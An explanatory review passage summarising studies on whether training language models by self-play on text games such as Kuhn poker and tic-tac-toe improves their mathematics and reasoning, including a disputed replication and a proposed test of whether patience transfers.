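If training on games made language models better at other things, the habits learned in games might carry over too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play on three short text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn's three-card poker and a simple negotiation. The reward depended only on the result. The same model played both sides, and in some games, such as Kuhn's, one side has an advantage, so the researchers compared each result with the average for that side of that game.

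They then tested the models on eight sets of mathematics and general reasoning problems. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no training in following instructions, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, and imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%. A model that had already learned to reason step by step improved much less, from 60.4% to 61.8%. Much of Qwen3-4B-Base's gain may therefore have come from learning to reason step by step, which other kinds of training also teach.

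Liu and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, look for patterns in the written reasoning. In samples from late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. It found calculations of expected value in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The games may have taught the model to analyse cases in mathematics, which is a plausible explanation for the improvement, but the similar rates don't prove it.

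In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the result by running the published code on the same base model. The model scored 50% on one set of competition problems before training and 45% after, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same set. The set has only 40 problems, so the fall amounts to two answers, but the two studies differ by much more than that.

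Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning doesn't distinguish useful reasoning from tricks that work only in one game, such as remembering that a king beats a queen. They had GPT-4 rate the reasoning in each game and gave more weight to games in which the reasoning was general and developed from turn to turn. Their model scored 60% on the same problems. The improvement no longer came from game results alone, but also from GPT-4's judgment of what good reasoning looks like.

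Most of these studies used very few games. *GameSmith* (2026) counts between one and six in earlier work and describes the supply of games as the main bottleneck. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, instead trained a small model on 100 games and compared it with copies trained on 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. They tested all of them on 3,100 new reasoning problems:

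| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The model trained on games scored 1.19 percentage points higher than the one trained on mathematics, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. The test problems included puzzles and games, which may have favoured the model trained on games. On separate tests of competition mathematics and software engineering, the changes were inconclusive.

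Two other studies report some transfer. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model that improved at hard mathematics after further training on logic puzzles alone. *MARSHAL* (2025) reports that self-play in cooperative and competitive two-player games made models better at working in groups. How far reinforcement learning carries over from one subject to another is still "actively debated", according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026).

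None of these results shows that patience transfers. A mathematics problem tests whether a model can reason its way to an answer, not whether it will accept a loss now for a gain later. To test for transfer, researchers could train a model on linked games in which an early loss brings a larger gain, then give it linked tasks of a completely different kind and count how often it accepts a similar loss.
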